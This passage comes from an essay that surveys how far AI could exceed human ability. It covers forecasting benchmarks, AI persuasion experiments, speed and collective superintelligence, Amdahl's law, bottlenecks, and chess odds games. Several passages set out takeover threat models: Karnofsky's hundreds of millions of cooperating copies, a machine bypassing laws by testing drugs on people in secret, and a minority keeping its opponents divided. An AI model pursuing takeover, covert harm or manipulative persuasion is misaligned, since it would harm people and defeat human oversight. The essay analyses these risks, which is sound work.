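| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than any group of leaders, although the heads of large companies earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that intelligence matters less for decisions with longer horizons.

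The data are weak evidence for this. The gap may only reflect how people get each job, since medical schools choose students largely by their grades and voters do not choose mayors that way. Among chief executives, average scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7, whereas one would expect them to fall if intelligence mattered less as decisions became more far-reaching. The figures also cover only differences among people, and the effect of intelligence far above the human range could be quite different.

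AI Impacts agrees that Barak and Edelman have noticed something real but makes three criticisms. First, the length of time matters less than how chaotic the system is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while a pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds. Second, although each extra bit of intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, doing as well as possible may still take great skill, because good rules of thumb may be hard to find. Third, if leaders need other qualities, such as charisma, that trade off against intelligence, this would explain the Swedish scores without reference to time horizons. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligence and people with narrow AI tools may be smaller than expected, but that the argument does not show it is close to zero.

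### What good forecasters do differently

Barak and Edelman's argument would be easier to judge if researchers knew how close the best human forecasters are to the limit. Kaj Sotala reviews the research on expert judgment in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Long experience makes people much better in some fields, including weather forecasting, chess, accounting and judging livestock. In others, such as clinical psychology, stockbroking, intelligence analysis and parole decisions, experienced people do little better than beginners.

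The main difference is feedback. A weather forecaster faces much the same task every day and learns the next day whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may get a different question each time and never find out the answer. Experts also need stable patterns to learn, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein thought long-term political forecasting had practically none.

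If people judge poorly in a field because it has no patterns, a machine can't find any either. But a machine that could study a million past cases might do much better than people if the field has patterns and they get too little feedback to learn them.

Political events turned out to be more predictable than experts' records suggested. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch by a certain date. The best became known as superforecasters. Although most had no special knowledge of the subjects, they reportedly beat professional analysts with access to secret information. The US intelligence agencies never confirmed this.

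Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the first year, superforecasters averaged about 0.125 and other participants 0.185. (Sotala's figures are twice as large because he uses another version of the score.) Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

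Sotala attributes superforecasters' success largely to their method. One of them, Bill Flack, had to forecast whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether polonium could survive in a body for years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel or a Palestinian rival and contamination after death by someone who wanted to blame Israel, and investigated each one. Superforecasters also made fine distinctions, such as between 3% and 4%, and rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% made the forecasts less accurate.

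A machine could use the same method but consider many more possibilities at once. People can usually keep track of only about three causes in a mental simulation, while computer models can include thousands. But more causes don't always help, since superforecasters probably considered only somewhat more than other people did. Even their accuracy falls toward chance for events three to five years away.

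### AI against the best forecasters

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people are already close to the limit in many areas, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They made testable predictions about two of these areas. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting political events, especially when the human forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

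At the time, the best forecasters were clearly ahead. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, uses several language models that break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and combine their forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, it ranked slightly above the typical superforecaster.

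The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters. The newest machines answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the machines with superforecasters' performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

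For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than they would have by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, so their similar scores may partly reflect the price both had seen.

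Live tournaments are a better test than past questions, because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Answers to past questions can leak into a model's training data or search results, so *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had caught up with people.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament that compares bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that a team of 10 professionals beat a team of the top 10 bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap is far too small to count as a real lead, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

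Individual professionals still did slightly better than individual bots. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

In another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, a bot was leading the summer competition, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He works with one of the companies that make such bots.)

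Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. Machines have matched trained humans but have not meaningfully outperformed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes its predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction false.

Their explanation is still unproved, because a tie between people and machines doesn't show that both are near the limit. Suppose the less likely outcome of every event had an irreducible 10% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster would then give the likelier outcome 90% each time and have an average Brier score of 0.09. Scores of around 0.08 may reflect chance of this kind, in which case there is almost nothing left to gain, or facts that forecasters could have found but missed, in which case there may be a lot. We can't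 tell which from the scores alone.

The next two years should help show whether forecasting has a low ceiling. Astral Codex Ten estimates that bots are improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, which would put them well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027. If they instead stop at about the human level while AI keeps improving at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling.

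### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much, remarking that being more intelligent is of little use in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But adults, unlike dogs, can understand arguments. A persuader can also influence them through advertising, romantic attachment and cults.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than people in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people.

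*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether AI can make people act against their own interests. Participants took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was more successful at both, and people it steered toward wrong answers earned less.

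Neither experiment refutes the prediction. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained ones. The stakes were also low, and it is much easier to talk someone into a wrong quiz answer than into handing over their savings. But both models did at least as well as untrained people, and both are old by the standards of late 2026. The ceiling on persuasion could be a little above the ability of the best salespeople or far above it.

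AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another, and guesses that the limit on its effectiveness may be fairly low. This would be a useful check, but it would show only what people have achieved. A machine might find methods that no person has tried, such as talking to someone every day for years and remembering everything they say.

### Headroom on tasks that matter

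The table covers tasks that could matter in a contest between people and a superintelligence. Headroom here means how far performance could rise above that of the best humans using ordinary software but no advanced AI.

| Task | Headroom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Large | In 2026, AI solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades |
| Finding security flaws in software | Large | Experts keep finding serious flaws in code that other experts checked years ago |
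| Predicting protein shapes | Large | AlphaFold 2 did far better than earlier methods |
| Planning delivery routes | Small | Existing programs already come within a fraction of a percent of the best route |
| Forecasting the weather on a given day months ahead | Small | Errors grow exponentially, and better measurements add only a few days |
| Predicting a person's exact thoughts and actions | Small | Chaos in the brain probably makes this impossible beyond very short times |
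| Forecasting political events up to a year ahead | Uncertain | Bots and professionals are level, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error is chance |
| Forecasting political events five years ahead | Uncertain | People do little better than chance, but may be missing patterns |
| Beating financial markets | Uncertain | Patterns tend to disappear once traders start to use them |
| Persuading people to act against their interests | Uncertain | AI has beaten untrained people at low stakes, but tests against skilled persuaders are lacking |
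| Long-term strategy for a company or country | Uncertain | Feedback is slow, and the Swedish data cover only differences among people |

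## Greater speed and numbers without deeper thought

A machine could have an advantage over the best human by doing the same work faster, or doing far more of it at once, even if it never had an idea that a top human couldn't have. Whether such a machine counts as a superintelligence is partly a matter of definition and doesn't change what it could accomplish.

### Three forms of superintelligence

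Bostrom's 2014 book gives separate definitions for three forms of superintelligence, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong thread *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system.
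- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares speed, collective, and quality superintelligence to ways of being a better baker. One baker bakes a cake faster, another bakes more cakes, and a third bakes better cakes.

Only the third of Bostrom's forms requires deeper thought, so in his view a system that thinks no better than a top human can still be superintelligent. Chalmers would disagree, since he doesn't count speed. The 2026 DeepMind definition requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, and enough fast copies of one good expert might do that.

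Bostrom thought the choice of form would matter less in the long run because each form of superintelligence, though best at different tasks, could eventually build the other two. For example, a physicist who thought a million times faster than normal could spend a thousand years of their own time learning how to design a better mind, while about nine hours passed for everyone else. This works only if a human-level mind can design a better one given enough time.

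### A century of thought in an hour

In a reply to Davis for MIRI, Rob Bensinger imagines a small community of artificial scientists whose only advantage over human ones is that they think a million times faster, a figure he takes from Bostrom's hardware comparisons. Each could do roughly 115 years of thinking in an hour, about 2,700 years' worth in a day, and 250,000 years' worth in three months. Bensinger compares them to someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably come to dominate that world.

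He was answering a remark in Davis's review that "all that running faster does is to save you time". Davis wrote that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do if you are willing to wait ten times as long.

Davis is right about what the two machines could eventually do, but people often can't wait. A vaccine that takes forty years of thought to design would not help someone who catches the disease this winter. At a million times human speed, that thinking would take 21 minutes. A human project lasting 2,700 years would have to pass through about ninety generations, each of which must learn what the last one knew.

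Sandberg (2018) lists several benefits of faster computing, including higher productivity, results that arrive in time to be useful, and better control through feedback. For example, people can balance a broom on one palm because they correct its tilt several times a second. Someone who could make a correction only every ten seconds would drop it, however well they understood how to balance it. Sandberg also warns that a fast decision may be poor because the machine has received little information by the time it decides.

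A millionfold speedup is an extreme figure. Amodei assumes that the "powerful AI" he expects will run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, it would do about four days of human thinking in an hour and a century of it in a year.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh objects that speed alone does not make anything more intelligent. Adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which greater speed may not be able to replace. Wilks (2019) also finds it hard to connect speed as such with any gain in a program's intelligence, since engineers can always get more raw speed by running processors in parallel. He argues that recognizing a pattern depends on a large memory and a reliable way of finding things in it.

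The dog example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability. But a speed superintelligence would start with the abilities of a person, who can already play chess and study it. More time would help such a mind a great deal on some problems and hardly at all on others. A person will find more errors in a tax return in a week than in an hour, but may be no closer to solving a crossword clue after ten hours than after one. If proving the Riemann hypothesis requires an idea that no human-level mind could have, a million years of thought would not produce it, though nobody knows whether any important problem requires such an idea.

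Walsh's point about experience is also partly right. A machine that does a century of thinking in an hour still gets only an hour of new information from the outside world. But practice that doesn't depend on the outside world can go much faster. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from scratch in three days.

Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the definition of intelligence used here, examines in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) why speed is hard to separate from intelligence. Suppose a whole society lives inside a computer, and someone speeds up the computer. The inhabitants and their surroundings all run faster, so they notice no change and do no better on any test they set one another. If only one inhabitant speeds up, the world seems to slow down for that person, who then has more time to think before each action and makes better choices. The others would reasonably conclude that this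 person had become more intelligent.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, speed contributes to it whenever a situation has a deadline, as most do.

### When thinking has to wait

Even the fastest thinker has to wait for concrete to set. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the rule for such cases in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a program would run if engineers could speed up only part of it. If a share *w* of a project's original time must go on waiting, and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

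overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k)

Thorstad uses this rule to argue against rapid self-improvement, but it applies equally to any other work. A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a million times as fast, the nine years shrink to about five minutes, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project is then only about ten times as fast as before.

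| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

When a tenth of the work has to wait, a millionfold increase in speed is barely more useful than a hundredfold one. The 0.1% row is closer to mathematics or programming, where a machine seldom waits for anything except other machines.

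Many jobs belong near the top of the table. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a worker who cannot move faster than the assembly line and a customer support agent who cannot talk faster than the customer. AI research has a similar limit, because training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware however clever the researchers are. Bensinger accepts the general point in a footnote. He writes that if a breakthrough needed a massive particle accelerator, building it might delay a superintelligence more than its thinking speed did, and people could monitor it more easily.

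Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but a planner with centuries to think could change the project. Suppose the year of waiting consists of ten consecutive experiments. If careful thought beforehand makes eight of them unnecessary, the wait falls to about ten weeks and the project becomes fifty times as fast instead of ten. Second Thoughts gives the reverse case, in which a poor plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, makes a project take four times as long. How much a fast thinker gains therefore depends on how much of the waiting is necessary, which people don't know because they have never had centuries to think about it.

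### Amodei's limiting factors

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), uses this example to explain what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He guesses that five things limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and an experiment often can't begin until the previous one ends.
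- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems would be only slightly more predictable to a very powerful AI than they are now.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many changes, including useful ones.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

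Amodei thinks millions of artificial geniuses could not transform the world in days, but he finds it just as implausible that they would add very little. He expects the limits on what they can do to loosen over time, since they could design a better particle accelerator or a way to test in a dish what now requires live animals.

Amodei's evidence that biology has room for this is the history of its most important tools. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, comes from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, but scientists took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way. A small number of researchers make most such discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The CRISPR example supports this well, but missed opportunities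 are easy to find in hindsight, and he does not count the ideas that looked equally good and failed.

Amodei has kept to this view. In an interview with Ross Douthat, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong thread, he doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at curing diseases than 100 million geniuses. He says that chess and Go have very high ceilings, but in biology "you just have to try things". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still estimates that AI will need 5 to 10 years to cure most major diseases.

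Critics disagree about how much the listed bottlenecks will slow progress. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will get in the way more than he thinks. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of the bottlenecks.

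Another critic, in the thread about Amodei's beliefs, asks why a superintelligence would need many experiments when the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Commenters there reply convincingly that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so nobody could deduce the existence of dogs from the laws alone. A superintelligence might still need far fewer experiments than people do.

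The thread's original poster argues that Amodei doesn't really believe in superintelligence, because he doesn't expect vastly greater intelligence to get past such bottlenecks quickly. Several commenters reply that a country of geniuses in a data center plainly is a superintelligence, and that he only expects it to have less impact. The two sides agree about what Amodei predicts but disagree about whether "superintelligence" describes a kind of mind or its effects.

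One of Amodei's five limits may not apply to a dangerous machine. He notes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster, and that an AI without them would raise the question of risk again. For example, a machine willing to test a drug on people in secret would not have to wait for clinical trials. His list is therefore less useful for estimating how fast AI could do harm than how fast it could do good.

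### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. He noted that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already own enough computers to run a great many copies.

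Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computing power used for training could then run more than 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, based on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist or programmer, and together they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

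Karnofsky says this danger doesn't depend on "superintelligence", by which he means abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Bostrom might well call the same population a collective superintelligence.

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion about fewer but more capable minds. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as other people. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

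Speed is usually a greater advantage than numbers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where someone working ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find the fact only a little sooner than one. A single fast mind can also do each group member's job in turn, without having to hold meetings. The group cannot always match the fast mind, because each step in a long calculation may depend on the one before. *New report*, which introduces a paper by Yudkowsky, lists this contrast between faster thought and more thought among its main topics.

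Large groups also coordinate badly. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form 499,500. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reports that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the additional scientists added almost nothing to the total. The commenter blames poor organization, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what the others write.

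Others in the discussion think the easy discoveries ran out. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first prizewinning experiment was fairly simple. Within years, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the base underneath. The physicist also doubts that science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

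The figures can't show whether discoveries are getting harder or science is poorly organized, because lists of significant advances may have room for only so many names per century, however much scientists discover. If discoveries are getting harder, 300 million artificial scientists will face the same hard problems as human ones, but if the trouble is organization, they might do much better than the same number of people.

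Machines may well be better organized than people. Second Thoughts points out that a human team often has to wait for the one person who understands some part of the project, whereas a team of AI systems could copy that member. The systems might also share memories directly, and they would not get tired or fall ill. Such advantages could, by the essay's guess, make them several times as productive as equally intelligent people. Bostrom adds that copies of one program could have closely matching goals.

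Copies also share their weaknesses. A million copies of the Go program KataGo would all miss the same slow encirclement that some of a million human players would notice. Similar goals don't guarantee cooperation either, since two copies working for rival companies may each try to make their own employer win.

Karnofsky assumes, without claiming to show, that the machines would cooperate against people, and asks what would follow. He also argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not protect people if their AI systems sided with one another. As the *could* in his title indicates, he is arguing that a takeover is possible. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay that works through his argument, finds that it seems to leave out the likely politics between countries and how messy events would be. Those factors make the takeover he describes less likely, but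 they don't reduce the number of copies that the computers could run.

### Whether a machine could understand what people cannot

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a machine could not have a higher kind of mind than people have. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) bases this on an analogy with computers. Any ordinary computer, even a laptop, can run every program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that people are universal in a similar way and can understand anything that has an explanation. If so, a machine could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to improve their own.

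Deutsch's view fits Walsh's example of the dog. Speeding up a dog doesn't help because it lacks the universal ability, but a person has that ability and would gain from every increase in speed.

The analogy with computers does not establish that people can understand everything. Someone who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand might never see why its move was good. Deutsch's better evidence is that people have explained atoms and distant galaxies, which evolution did not prepare them to understand. But people would have trouble listing what they cannot understand, so their successes are a biased sample.

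Bostrom thought that quality superintelligence might differ from us as we differ from other animals, or as most people differ from someone who lacks a particular mental ability. People who cannot recognize faces, for instance, can often still identify a friend by hair, voice and walk, but they take longer and make more mistakes. Deutsch could reply that this supports his view, because they eventually reach the same answer by another method.

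The reply makes the dispute matter less in practice. Suppose a machine needs an afternoon to understand an idea, and a person would need ten thousand years and a warehouse of notes. Deutsch can say the person could understand it in principle, and Bostrom can say the machine is smarter, but nobody alive will ever understand the idea. The Riemann proof may already be a mild example, since its unfinished translation into ordinary prose would take a lifetime to read.

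Some critics of the word "superintelligence" similarly argue that faster processors, larger memories and instant copying give a machine better tools for the same kind of thinking, just as a crane lifts more than a person but is still only lifting. They add that an answer nobody could explain to a patient learner, even in principle, would not be intelligent at all. This last claim is too strong, because a chess move that nobody can explain can still win the game.

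These critics still worry that a better-equipped machine with an ordinary flaw, such as two conflicting instructions, could do enormous damage at electronic speed before anyone noticed. Deutsch's argument also allows speed and memory far beyond the human level, so it is compatible with Bensinger's scientists, who think for a century in an hour, and with Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. Deutsch expects people to keep up by using the same technology. But a person who buys a faster computer still thinks at the speed of neurons, while a program can move to that computer as soon as someone builds it.

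## How far a limited advantage carries

A machine could be more intelligent than every person and still be unable to control what people do. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence would compare to people as a person compares to a mouse, rather than as Einstein compares to everyone else. Davis raised this possibility by asking what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have larger brains than mice but don't control what mice do.

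Davis also questioned Bostrom's evidence that intelligence brings power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power over other apes. Davis replied that the much larger increase before that had no such effect. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but chimpanzees never became dominant. Power therefore doesn't rise in proportion to brain size, and we can't tell from the history of brains whether the next increase in intelligence would bring very little power or a great deal.

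In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski accepts that minds much smarter than ours may be possible, perhaps twice as smart or sixty thousand times. But he gives examples in which the smarter side fails to get its way. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking understands far more than the cat does, but he can't make it go in if it refuses. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but Cegłowski expects that he would have failed too. In the Emu War of 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were eating farmers' wheat, but the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up after a few weeks.

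Hawking's trouble with the cat shows that intelligence achieves little without some way to act. But he could have asked an assistant for help, and vets routinely use a towel to get unwilling cats into carriers. The emus' victory was short-lived. The government paid hunters a bounty for each dead bird, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. In both examples, the more intelligent side had little at stake when its first method failed. People have never eradicated mice worldwide, but they have cleared them from whole islands to protect seabirds.

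### Chimpanzees and culture

The usual reply to Davis is Bensinger's comparison between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people of the same weight, but probably fewer than 300,000 still live in the wild, and their future depends on people. Unlike elephants, people can make tools, plan together and change their surroundings to suit themselves, so their intelligence gives them power over other species.

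People disagree about the cause of this lead. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human power comes mainly from culture and much less from individual brains. Culture here means the stock of tools, techniques and habits that each generation learns from the last and adds to. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food on their way back across Australia in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely. Burke and Wills did not know all the steps and died despite having plenty of nardoo to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

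Henrich also cites an experiment that compared chimpanzees with children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from what someone else did.

If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence about a machine whose only advantage is a better brain. Such a machine might resemble Burke and Wills, capable people in a place they did not understand. But culture is of little use to a mind that can't learn it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to use a spoon but never learned to speak.

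Machines would inherit much of human culture, at least the part that people have written down. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a current one can explain how to prepare nardoo. They lack some of the knowledge that people have never put into words, such as how a good weld feels. They also don't inherit factories, bank accounts or anyone's trust.

The chimpanzee comparison is also misleading because people would keep their culture, including its accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees have almost no technology and face opponents who have accumulated theirs over thousands of years. A new machine would start with the same knowledge as its human opponents, who would also own the factories. It would gain a lead like ours over chimpanzees only if it added to that knowledge much faster than people did and kept the additions to itself.

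Henrich's theory gives some reason to think machines could do this. He argues that large, well-connected groups invent more and forget less. Millions of copies of a program that immediately shared every discovery would be an exceptionally large and well-connected group. His objection is therefore a reason to worry less about a single brilliant machine and more about a large population of them.

### Small edges in repeated contests

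Even if Barak and Edelman are right that extra intelligence gives only a small edge in long-term strategy, a small edge can decide a long contest. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning each round, independent of the other rounds. In 101 rounds it should win about 61, and luck typically changes that number by about five. It loses the contest only if it wins 50 or fewer, so it wins about 98% of the time.

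| Chance of winning each round | Majority of 11 rounds | Majority of 101 rounds | Majority of 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

Casinos make their money from a small edge repeated over many bets. In some contests the edge also grows, because the winner of one round enters the next with more money, information or allies. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen uses this point to argue that slightly better solutions can have large consequences. For example, if two companies start with equal capital and one's grows 1% a month faster, that company will have more than three times as much as its rival after ten years.

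A limited advantage helps much less when there are few rounds. A side with a 60% chance of winning each round still loses a best-of-three contest 35% of the time. A machine that had one chance to seize power, and would be switched off if it failed, could not rely on its advantage adding up over many rounds.

It also fails when the rounds depend on one another. Suppose a war has 100 battles in five campaigns of 20, and whoever wins the first battle of a campaign wins the rest of it. The war then has only five independent rounds, and a side with a 60% chance of winning each one wins the war 68% of the time. A single mistaken belief can link rounds in the same way, since a general's skill in each battle won't make up for having the wrong map.

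Greater resources can also protect the weaker player. Suppose each side stakes one coin per round and they play until one runs out. Against an opponent with a practically unlimited supply, a player who wins 60% of rounds has a 33% chance of never running out if they start with one coin, 87% with five and 98% with ten. The better player mainly needs enough coins to survive early bad luck.

That result overstates the better player's chances, because it assumes that the opponent's wealth doesn't help them win rounds. In a battle, having more soldiers usually does help. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when every soldier can shoot at every opponent. If one army is ten times as large as the other, each soldier in the small army faces ten times as much fire, and the small army has ten times as many opponents to defeat. Its soldiers would have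 to be 10 × 10 = 100 times as effective to fight on equal terms.

If the large army instead attacks in ten groups, one after another, each as big as the small army, then in Lanchester's model the small army's soldiers need to be only ten times as effective as their opponents. This gives an intelligent minority a strong reason to keep its opponents divided, and those opponents an equally strong reason to act together.

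Time also limits the number of rounds, since by Amdahl's law a fast thinker may spend most of a project waiting for steps it can't speed up. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) found in simulations that bottlenecks shrink the more intelligent agent's advantage.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess offers a rare way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

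Ordinary chess programs are far better than people at normal chess, but they do badly when they start without a major piece. The amateur who ran the experiment in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* beat Stockfish when it started without its queen. A commenter there, a much stronger player, beat it on the first attempt when it started without a rook.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run programs designed for odds games, explains the problem in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A program that searches deeply finds that every move loses against perfect play. It then picks the move that would last longest against another program, which is rarely the move most likely to confuse a person.

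Kaufman's programs are versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program. The developers made them search less deeply by limiting them to about 20,000 positions per move, later raised to 30,000, when they start without a knight, and to 800 when they start without a queen. The programs then play moves that a perfect opponent would refute but a person will often answer wrongly. The developers also trained a version specifically for odds games. Starting without a knight, this version won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost ten.

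In fast games, Leela beats even the best players in the world when it starts without a knight. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, according to the thread about the Benjamin match. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players ever, won one game, drew two and lost 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version.

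Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook, and that he had earlier drawn a match of even faster games in which it started without a queen.

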